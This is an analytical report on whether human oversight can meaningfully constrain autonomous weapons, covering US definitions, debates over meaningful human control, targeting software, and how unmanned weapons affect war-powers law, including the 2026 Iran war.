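# Can human oversight constrain autonomous weapons when humans make the wars and choose to deploy them?

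## What is an autonomous weapon, and where do people make the decisions?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator after a person activates it. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American rules on these weapons in 2023, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have fielded them since the early 1980s, often as automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Newer designs can carry software that compares camera images with a stored library of targets, such as a particular model of tank.

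States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. The states have not agreed on a definition of the weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban. The United States does not support a ban, and its policy does not prohibit the weapons.

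Much of the disagreement is about human oversight, meaning any human decision, rule or inquiry that can change whether or how a force uses a weapon. Many governments treat oversight as the main protection against wrongful attacks. Sceptics reply that the overseers work for the same states that go to war, buy the weapons and choose to deploy them. Judging between these views requires knowing which weapons are at issue and at what points people make decisions.

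### Three classes of weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines its categories of weapon by what the operator does, however sophisticated the machine is. Commentators make much the same division by saying that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, where the loop is the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and firing.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, so the human is in the loop. Horowitz's example is a radar-guided missile. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, picks up a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and if the radar is on the roof of a hospital, the missile hits the hospital. It still counts as semi-autonomous because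 a person chose the target beforehand. The Department of Defense expressly includes such "fire and forget" munitions, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is within the seeker's range when it turns on.

An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the human is on the loop. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, can work this way. When more missiles are approaching than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun targets and fires at them automatically. The American definition requires that the operator be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it doesn't specify how much time that leaves the operator.

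When nobody supervises an autonomous weapon, the human is out of the loop. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that carries a warhead and circles over an area until its sensor picks up an enemy radar, then dives into it. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the American definition. The reason is that whoever launches it may have chosen only a type of target and an area, whereas a pilot who fires a radar-homing missile has a particular radar in mind.

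The Department of Defense also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons, since they can attack without further input. Public statements sometimes obscure this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a June 2026 statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", though the directive does not require this.

The boundary between the classes can be hard to apply in the field. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. Tan imagines a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt them one at a time, it is unclear whether the original human choice still covers each tank, and the directive does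 not specify how tightly bound a group must be.

The same drone can also change class depending on its owner's settings and orders. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm when they run on the company's Lattice software. If its owner let it carry out a whole mission unwatched, an Altius would be an autonomous weapon with the human out of the loop. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", which makes it operator-supervised. But Tan reports that, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort, which would make it semi-autonomous in practice.

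The directive's wording partly explains the ambiguity. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon can do, and a semi-autonomous one by what people intend it to do. A drone with an unused ability to choose its own targets fits both definitions. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which mode a force used. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Russian and Ukrainian drones that continue an attack after jamming cuts their radio link raise similar doubts.

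### Weapons and targeting software

Much military AI does not fire weapons. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a programme of record in March 2026, gathers classified and open sources into a dashboard for commanders and may recommend actions. Targeting software proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it does not cover this software.

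Horowitz distinguishes between the two because he thinks they go wrong in different ways. He worries more about the software, particularly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. He expects this bias to be worst among senior leaders, who may lack the training and procedures that apply to troops in the field.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), would broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets by itself. They point out that the American test is based on function, namely whether a system can select and engage targets without an operator. Software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones could soon meet that test as well as any single drone. A definition limited to munitions would leave the software that chooses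 the targets outside the rules.

This argument is persuasive for software that orders strikes on its own. Software whose suggestions a person must approve does not meet Bondar and Mande's definition, although they also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include Maven and much else. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. The practical difference for oversight is that targeting software needs a person's approval before each strike, at least formally, while an autonomous weapon may strike a particular target that no one has approved. With targeting software, the doubt is over how much thought goes into the approval.

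### How much human control?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists the report's three elements of such control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

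*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for CCW delegates by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, traces the idea to two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the signal, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control. The word "meaningful" signals that governments still have to settle what kind of control is necessary.

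Article 36 calls for this control "over individual attacks". Roff and Moyes conclude that general orders from a headquarters cannot meet this demand, and that a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They concede that the law does not fix how far apart the targets of a single attack may be, or how long the attack may last.

The American standard is looser. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and varies with the weapon and the setting. It says judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. A commander who understands a weapon, picks the area and the hours, and releases it with due care could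 meet this standard without seeing the target. Horowitz adds that the directive mainly governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. In his account, separate policy, based on the law of war, obliges people to take part in decisions to use force.

Trabucco doubts that Article 36's elements add up to a distinct standard. She argues that the law of war already requires the information, that making a positive action compulsory gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability comes after the attack and so has no effect on how the system behaves. Roff and Moyes disagree about accountability, arguing that people who expect to face consequences take more care beforehand. They have the stronger argument about how people behave, but it depends on the consequences being real.

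### Two bodies of law

The law on going to war governs when a state may use force at all. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how wars are fought and applies to every side, whoever started the war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take precautions to spare civilians. Roff and Moyes base their argument on the duty of precaution. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that the United States signed but never ratified, places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes interpret those words to mean that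 human beings bear the duty for each individual attack.

Because the two bodies of law are separate, a soldier who supervises a weapon in an unlawful war can obey every rule of the law of war. The leaders who started the war are responsible for starting it. Legal reviews of weapons, targeting rules and the supervisor's power to stop an attack operate within the law of war, so a state can apply them faithfully in a war it had no right to begin.

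### The decisions behind one strike

Trabucco opens her essay with an imagined strike. An AI-equipped MQ-9 Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operators receive an alert and a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left, and the strike kills six noncombatants.

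This drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definitions because it could attack without an answer from the operator. It is also operator-supervised if the operator's rejection would have stopped it in time. Trabucco mentions the developers, the campaign planner and the operator, but a full list of the human decisions behind such a strike is longer.

1. **Going to war.** Political leaders decide to start a war or to join one.
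2. **Funding.** Officials request money for a drone that can strike by itself, and legislators vote for it.
3. **Design.** Engineers decide what the drone does when no answer comes. Here silence has the same effect as consent; had they made holding fire the default, the vehicle would have driven on. Designers also choose what the operator sees. Trabucco notes that a screen showing a 95 percent chance of an enemy may draw a different response from one that stresses the 5 percent chance of a mistake.
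4. **Testing.** Testers choose the conditions for the trials, which may or may not include an operator who hesitates, and decide what rate of error is tolerable.
5. **Approval for fielding.** Lawyers and senior officials accept the weapon for use, under a process that Directive 3000.09 sets out.
6. **Rules of engagement.** These are the orders that say when, where and against whom a force may fire. In the story, a campaign planner has authorised the drone to strike in remote areas.
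7. **Area and time.** A commander sends the drone to this place at this hour, within fifteen seconds' drive of people's homes.
8. **Launch.** Someone activates the drone with its power to strike switched on.
9. **Supervision.** The operator has about fourteen seconds in which to read the alert, judge the target and answer.
10. **Inquiry.** Investigators establish what happened. Commanders or courts then decide whether anyone answers for the deaths, and whether the drone flies again with the same settings.

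In Trabucco's story, public discussion focuses on the operator, who makes one of these ten decisions, or two if the same person launched the drone. She thinks this focus is wrong because people can build control into a weapon at earlier stages, but she does not claim that all the stages together amount to meaningful human control. Roff and Moyes also want control before, during and after use, but they do not accept an earlier decision as a substitute for judgment about the attack itself. This strike fails their standard, however careful the planner was, because no human ordered it. Under the American standard, the answer depends on whether the planner's permission and a fourteen-second window allowed an "appropriate" level of judgment, and two competent officers could disagree about that.

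The sections that follow take these decisions in order, from the choice to go to war to the inquiry after a strike.

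## What is the argument that oversight is weak, and what would refute it?

Sceptics of human oversight accept that people make every decision behind an autonomous weapon's strike, but they doubt that any of these people will obstruct the others. Their argument has five steps.

1. Oversight protects people only if it can change how a force uses a weapon.
2. The overseers belong to the state that wants to use the weapon. Oversight is therefore self-restraint, and a state can drop a restraint that it has placed on itself.
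3. The decisive choices, such as going to war, buying the weapon and fixing what it may attack, come before any supervisor looks at a screen.
4. A supervisor checks that the weapon does what its commanders want, and so cannot correct what they want.
5. Oversight therefore seldom changes how a force uses a weapon, and it gives weak protection.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 are separate reasons for the same conclusion, and someone may accept one while rejecting the rest. This report calls them the self-restraint argument, the timing argument and the obedience argument.

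The argument's premises have support from different writers, several of whom reject its conclusion. Roff and Moyes doubted in their 2016 briefing that designers would build human control into weapons unless people outside the process demanded it. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), describes autonomous weapons as executing targeting rules that people programmed before activation. He also expects combat between machines to become too fast for anyone to supervise. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), finds human control at many points in a weapon's life, exercised by the programmers who set its parameters, the workers who label its training data and the people who use it.

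*Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines meaningful human control as whatever measures ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and all legal and ethical limits. The post does not state ICRC policy. Checking whether a weapon obeys the commander's intent does not involve judging that intent.

### Restraint within a state

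The usual reply to the self-restraint argument is that a state is many people with different duties and powers. The legislator who votes on the money, the lawyer who reviews the weapon and the general who writes the rules of engagement answer to different superiors. A limit that one of them sets is an outside restraint on the others. Even a limit that a whole government sets on itself can hold for a while, if lifting it requires a vote or months of staff work, or would cause public embarrassment.

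Military organisations also build restraint into the chain of command, as Heather Roff describes in *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), a post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. American doctrine distinguishes positive control, the assurance that forces carry out authorised orders, from negative control, the prevention of any unauthorised use. Commanders hold different degrees of authority and may delegate some of it. Roff thinks most disputes about autonomous weapons are really about how much they may delegate.

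Negative control is a real restraint on subordinates, who can't use a weapon without permission, but it doesn't prevent uses that the leadership has authorised. To answer the self-restraint argument, one would have to show that something restrains the people with the authority to order an attack.

Dividing the work among many people can also make each of them less careful. Bo cites an account by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan of how the people behind a strike explain civilian deaths to themselves. The officer who estimated the casualties may feel the commander pushed for an unrealistic figure. The commander may believe the strike was within acceptable limits and the information was good. Everyone can blame the intelligence. Bo expects AI to worsen this by adding more layers of decision-making. Involving many people restrains a state only if at least one of them has both the power to refuse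 and a reason to.

Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology who defends some unsupervised weapons, sets this problem aside. He assumes that states and companies act in good faith and at least try to obey the law, because he thinks no rules would matter if they acted in bad faith. Many governments fall between good and bad faith. A government may intend to obey the law but read it loosely when a weapon is useful, and accept a strict reading only when a court, a legislature or its own lawyers insist. Oversight matters most for these governments, and Wood's assumption leaves them out.

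The reply that a state's powers are divided therefore shows that a state can restrain itself. How often states do so is a factual question that we can't settle by describing how they are organised.

### Decisions made in advance

According to the timing argument, early decisions are a reason to think oversight is weak. The ICRC post draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Software consists of instructions in which people have written down how to decide, even when those instructions describe a way of learning. Choosing an autonomous weapon over an ordinary one therefore means choosing a decision process that people fixed earlier and a machine executes over a decision that a person makes during the attack. The philosopher Michael Robillard has likewise argued that such weapons carry out human decisions.

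The post concedes that the character of the decision may change. An operator might still pick single targets, or might make only a broad, policy-like choice for the software to apply. The post also accepts that some legal duties may require substantial direct human involvement. A commenter objected that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will learn. The reply was that developers would have to limit what it could learn and verify the result. The reply left open whether a weapon would need a new legal review each time it learned something significant.

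Wood develops the idea using Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. He argues that control in the policy loop can be enough, even when nobody can recall or override the weapon after launch.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The people who deploy it can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night, when tanks are out but farmers have stopped work. They can also add a camera and require every sensor to agree before the weapon fires. Its range and a shut-off timer limit where and when it can strike. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and the weapon does so, each hit carries out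 the soldier's wish. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending", but only if the people who deploy it know its weaknesses well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, and his main example is targeting software. Because the machine makes its recommendation first, automation bias can lead the person who must approve it to defer. On this view, a strike that a person approved can involve less human judgement than one that nobody watched. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this.

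Wood also criticises the demand for control over individual attacks as a ban in disguise, pointing out that it would rule out anti-missile systems that militaries have used for decades. He and Roff disagree less than this suggests. In CERL's post, Roff insists that meaningful human control meant processes and rules that people create and govern, never physical control of each shot. She says Moyes chose the individual attack as his unit to limit a weapon in time and space, for example by confining it to a marked area. She adds that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

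The conditions that Roff and Moyes set out in 2016 are close to Wood's. They start with Article 36's original list of information, positive action and accountability, and add predictable, reliable and transparent technology and the possibility of timely intervention. That intervention could come from another automated system, and "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. They reject a decision so broad that the commander can no longer predict what the weapon will encounter. Wood also wants narrow limits on area and time, but Roff and Moyes disagree with him about how much a single human decision may cover.

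These replies show that the timing argument is wrong about oversight in general, because oversight includes the early decisions. They don't refute the narrower claim that watching an attack adds little when the decisions before it were bad. They also make it more important whether anyone can contest those early decisions.

A weapon could be under full human control, as Wood uses the phrase, while nothing constrained its use. He writes that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is exercising it with gross negligence. Control in this sense helps to show who is responsible for a shot, but it does not make the shooter any more careful.

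### Heller and his critics

Many opponents of autonomous weapons want a person to judge each attack because they trust human judgement more than a machine's. Heller replies that they are imagining an ideal soldier, who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and acts as intended, and that no such soldier exists.

Heller cites a 1993 experiment by Bruce Perrin and colleagues with officers trained in ship air defence. In six 18-minute simulations, the officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft from clues such as radar emissions, airline schedules, intercepted radio traffic and changes of height and speed. They neglected how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable each source of information was. They also gave more weight to evidence that supported their final conclusion, and remembered more of it. Experienced officers showed the same biases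 as trainees. Heller finds little evidence that training can remove such biases, least of all in combat.

The supervisor of an autonomous weapon also has these weaknesses, plus either too much trust in the machine (automation bias) or too little. Programmers and the people who activate the weapon mostly make their decisions before the fighting, in calmer conditions. Heller would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which puts the human judgement at that earlier stage.

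He adds that militaries have long attacked targets that nobody picked out individually. The CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range of its sonar. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a suspected position so that any enemy there will move or shoot back.

Schwarz and Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war, argue that the critics' case doesn't depend on an ideal human. They hold that the law of war was always meant for flawed people, and that killing has a moral meaning a machine cannot grasp. A soldier who fires at a suspected position may not know who is there, but knows what it is to kill someone. They also think the AI-based weapons that worry critics most will choose targets by much broader criteria than the CAPTOR did.

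Their other objection is that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. They want to judge a system by what it does rather than what its makers promise. Heller cites a weapon detector's accuracy of nearly 95 percent, but that figure came from a promotional video for a product that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

Bo rejects comparing humans with machines at all, because most armies plan to use them together and the errors of each contribute to the errors of the other. She also points out that an accuracy rate describes only the sample on which testers measured it, and that there are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare it with.

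Heller replied to all three critics. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers could there, and that the state must show that it can. He thinks machines may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. He agrees that companies' claims deserve suspicion. In mixed teams, he wants people in the loop only where the machine cannot be trusted.

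Heller's standard is reasonable but hard to apply. Doubts about the accuracy of particular AI systems will become outdated as the systems improve. The shortage of figures on human error is a more lasting obstacle. Heller cites some figures on misidentified targets in Iraq and Afghanistan, so some comparison between humans and AI systems is possible, but a state would need figures for the kind of combat it was planning.

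If he is right, losing the live supervisor matters less, and the timing argument is much weaker. But he doesn't answer the self-restraint argument, because the state that must prove its weapon's quality usually also judges the proof. He doesn't answer the obedience argument either, because a weapon that follows the law more exactly than soldiers do still attacks whichever lawful targets its owner chooses.

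### Correcting the commander

The obedience argument is too strong as stated. The ICRC post's definition of control mentions legal and ethical limits as well as the commander's intent, and those limits forbid some things a commander may want. So an overseer who applies the law of war has a standard that does not come from the commander.

That standard binds an aggressor's army as much as a defender's, and *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) explains the practical reason. If a side's duties depended on the justice of its cause, armies would comply less, enforcement would become hopelessly political and more people would suffer. A lawyer in an aggressor's army can therefore use the law of war to oppose an attack on civilians, though not the war itself. This reply refutes the claim that oversight can never correct a commander, but not the claim that it cannot correct the decision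 to fight.

Shany and Shereshevsky also argue for keeping a person who can hold back when the law would allow an attack. They accept, for the sake of argument, that machines might follow the law better than soldiers do, but they argue that the law permits force against legitimate targets and never requires it.

Soldiers use permitted force selectively, and Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would use it all the time, against every legitimate target. They illustrate this with a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made well known. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but did not, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired.

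For this reason they define meaningful human control more narrowly than Roff or Wood do. A person must be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement, and earlier choices about design or deployment do not count. They care that another outcome is possible, whether the person holds back from mercy, principle or whim. They connect this possibility with human dignity, both for the soldier, who can choose, and for the enemy, who can hope to be spared.

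They concede that the case for a human could give way if machines did dramatically better and greatly reduced suffering. It would also weaken if designers built weapons that imitated human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to. Heller thinks that sparing people whom soldiers may lawfully kill is more likely to make war less humane, because of the other emotions that come with compassion.

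This is the most direct answer to the obedience argument, because a person who holds back does not do what the commander wanted. How much this achieves is uncertain. The law of war does not oblige a soldier to fire, but a superior's lawful order can. Orwell could see the man he spared, and his story doesn't show how often someone at a distant screen, with a few seconds to decide, would do the same. Commanders can also build in some restraint beforehand by giving a weapon a shorter list of targets than the law allows. The list can't account for a detail like a man holding up his trousers, but it can spare whole classes of people on every mission.

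Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose in *Meaningful Human Command* to speak of human command instead of control. They rely on Australian military doctrine, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, method and end state of an operation, sets the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues think "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Roff would dispute that reading, since she denies that the phrase ever required physical control. The group of experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva has moved to another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

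"Command" is a good word for the role people still have as weapons act more independently, and it makes the obedience problem easier to see. Mission command depends on mutual trust and on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines satisfy several of its principles only in some contexts. A human subordinate who understands a bad purpose may question it or delay, but a machine that reliably carries out its commander's intent will do so even when that intent is bad.

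### The test of constraint

Some of these writers disagree because they use "control" to mean different things: responsibility for an attack, a weapon's reliability in following orders, or the power to stop it. It is more useful to ask whether a control constrains people, meaning that it sometimes changes what those who want to use the weapon do.

A control may lead to a cancelled purchase, a smaller area of operation, a delay or an aborted strike, and it need not do so every time to have an effect. The effect may also leave no trace, because engineers who expect the lawyers to reject a design may never propose it. A low rate of refusals therefore proves little by itself. Comparing what people asked for with what they got, or the same force before and after a rule changed, is more informative. Even if such a comparison shows that a control has some effect, the effect may still be too small.

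The test also indicates what would refute each part of the sceptical case. The self-restraint argument would be weaker if there were cases in which a legislature, lawyer or court stopped their own state from using a weapon the military wanted. The rest of the timing argument would be weaker if supervisors regularly halted wrong attacks that earlier decisions had let through. Evidence against the obedience argument would have to show overseers making leaders give up something they wanted, or soldiers using less force than their commanders expected. If such cases are very rare, the sceptics are largely right.

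A control can exist on paper and fail in practice. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using the American Project Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. That speed alone does not show that the control fails, because someone working at that pace might still reject a few targets.

The reported use of Lavender, Israeli software that marked people as targets, is a clearer case. Bo quotes an account from +972 Magazine in which a source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure that the person was male. A human formally approved every strike, but this check could change the outcome only if the software had marked a woman, not if it had marked the wrong man.

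## Do autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war?

Controls on weapons do not govern the decision to go to war, which comes before any strike. In the United States, the outside checks on that decision are Congress, the courts and the voters. Some critics think autonomous weapons weaken these checks too. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS in 2026 that using AI to take people out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war.

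### Fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders of democracies need public support for a war, and deaths among their own soldiers erode it. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, note that American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. A drone keeps its pilot out of danger. Walsh and Schulzke compare the loss of two American aircraft over Bosnia in 1995. The pilot Scott O'Grady evaded capture for six days after his aircraft went down, and his rescue was a major media event. The loss of a Predator drone that August attracted much less attention.

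Walsh and Schulzke connect this to a standard theory in which states bargain to avoid the costs of fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 20. Fighting is worth 40 to A (60 minus 20) and 20 to B (40 minus 20), so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 40 and 80. If unmanned weapons cut A's cost to 5, A will hold out for at least 55, and the range of possible settlements shrinks from 40 to 25. Some settlements would still suit both sides, so lowering the cost of fighting does not by itself cause a war. But a narrower range leaves less room for error when one side misjudges the other.

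The record of American drone strikes fits the theory. The United States launched no more than four strikes a year in Pakistan before 2008, then about 36 in 2008 and about 122 in 2010. It also used drones in Yemen and Somalia, and it was not an official party to any of the three conflicts. Bode and Huelss (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* that having drones made some states regard targeted killing as acceptable. The strike counts can't show what the United States would have done without drones. It might have sent crewed aircraft or commandos in some cases and left other targets alone. Strikes in Pakistan also fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, although the United States still had drones.

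Making a drone autonomous adds little to its pilot's safety, since a remote pilot is already far from the fighting. Autonomy matters more for scale, because a force that needs a trained operator for every drone can fly only as many drones as it has operators. Autonomous machines could also replace infantry and ships' crews, who still face enemy fire.

### Experiments on public support

Walsh and Schulzke tested the effect on American opinion in a series of survey experiments run by the polling firm YouGov. In such experiments, researchers describe a possible military action and vary details, such as the weapon, between groups of respondents. Both Democrats and Republicans preferred drone strikes to sending ground troops, although Democrats saw less value in using force. *Prone to Drone*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports experiments that varied the type and amount of risk. Participants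 thought drones were less risky than ground forces, which increased their support for military force.

In a later paper (2020), McDonald and the book's co-author Walsh did not find this effect. Support for military action did not differ between people who read about drone strikes and people who read about ground troops. FORRT's replication database lists the paper as a failed replication in its entry *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*.

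The 2020 paper was about "information equivalence", the problem that changing one detail in a story can change what readers assume about the rest. Someone who reads about ground troops may imagine a longer war or a more important goal than someone who reads about drones, and may be reacting to those assumptions. FORRT took its verdict from the paper's abstract, so "failed" is a rough label. Still, the results are too mixed to give a reliable estimate of how much drones raise support for war.

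The drones in these experiments also had human pilots. People may feel differently about a machine that picks its own targets, and their unease could offset some of the political advantage of keeping soldiers safe. Public opinion may also restrain leaders less than the argument assumes. Walsh and Schulzke describe research in which citizens mostly follow their own party's politicians when leaders disagree about a war.

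### What counts as "hostilities"

Unmanned weapons have a clearer effect on the law. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from fighting wars without its approval. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) explains the resolution's time limit. A president who sends forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must end the forces' involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that he needs them to withdraw the troops safely.

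The law does not define "hostilities". A House committee report from the time said the word was somewhat broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975, lawyers for the State and Defense Departments offered a narrower definition, in which American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. An attack may fall outside that definition if the enemy cannot fire back.

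The Obama administration relied on this reading in 2011, when American forces continued to support NATO's air campaign in Libya after the 60-day limit expired on 20 May. In *Libya and War Powers*, his Senate testimony as the State Department's legal adviser, Koh (2011) argued that four factors together kept the operation outside the rule: the United States had a limited, supporting mission, its forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest.

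Slate (2011) pointed out that the claim about danger owed much to drones, because Libyan troops could not exchange fire with a machine at 15,000 feet or kill a pilot who was not on board. But drones were only part of the case. American crews also flew over Libya, and Koh had to explain why their extra "danger pay" did not mean that they were in hostilities. Presidents had also found ways around the 60-day rule long before they had armed drones. Koh noted that earlier administrations had not applied it to Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 or to Somalia in 1993, where American troops plainly were fighting.

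Congress was divided over Koh's argument. John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agreed that the operation did not count as hostilities and said, "No American is being shot at." But his committee approved a text stating that the Libyan operations, including strikes by unmanned aircraft, were hostilities under the law.

In 2025 President Trump's administration made a simpler argument. On 2 September it began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it said were smuggling drugs, and by 2 November, the day before the 60-day limit was due to expire, it had killed 65 people in 15 strikes. According to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official said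 the law concerned "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Drones carried out most of the strikes, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

This departed from earlier practice. Presidents had several times reported long-range strikes as hostilities when American forces were in little danger, including missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, adds that a resolution Congress passed in 2020 treated the drone killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani as hostilities. The administration also maintained that it was in an armed conflict with the smugglers, which is hard to reconcile with the House committee's view that "hostilities" was the broader term.

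Koh's argument depended on the size of the mission and the risk of escalation as well as the danger to Americans. The 2025 argument, as the official put it, depends only on the danger to Americans. Taken literally, it would let a president use autonomous weapons against another country indefinitely, however many people they killed, as long as the other side could not reach any American forces. No president has tried to apply it on that scale.

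### Congress and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, without authorisation from Congress. By May the war had killed 13 American service members and injured 404, according to Now Georgia's *US Senate again rejects resolution to force authorization for Iran war*. Anderson thought that the argument based on low-risk air operations would be hard to reconcile with a war of this size.

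The administration argued about timing instead. On 1 May, when the 60 days ran out, Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. American ships were blockading Iranian ports at the time, and on 19 April American forces had fired on an Iranian-flagged vessel to disable its engine. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) reports that when Trump resumed the bombing in the summer, the administration seemed to treat it as a new set of hostilities with its own 60 days. Critics call this approach "salami slicing", and President Biden had used it for strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria.

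Members of Congress tried repeatedly to end the war. On 30 April the Senate rejected a withdrawal measure by 47 votes to 50 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days*, 2026). By June, Lawfare counted seven failed resolutions in the Senate and two in the House. Then a few legislators, mostly Republicans, changed their position. The House passed H. Con. Res. 86, which directed the president to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran, and on 23 June the Senate agreed by 50 votes to 48 (Reuters, 2026). Two Republican senators were absent, and The Washington Times (2026) wrote that the Democrats had timed the vote to take advantage of their absence.

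Congress had never before passed a concurrent resolution ordering a withdrawal under the 1973 law. Trump did not comply. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president for signature, and most lawyers doubt that it binds him, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in 1983 in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*. Demand Progress, a campaign group, replies that no court has ruled on the war powers procedure itself.

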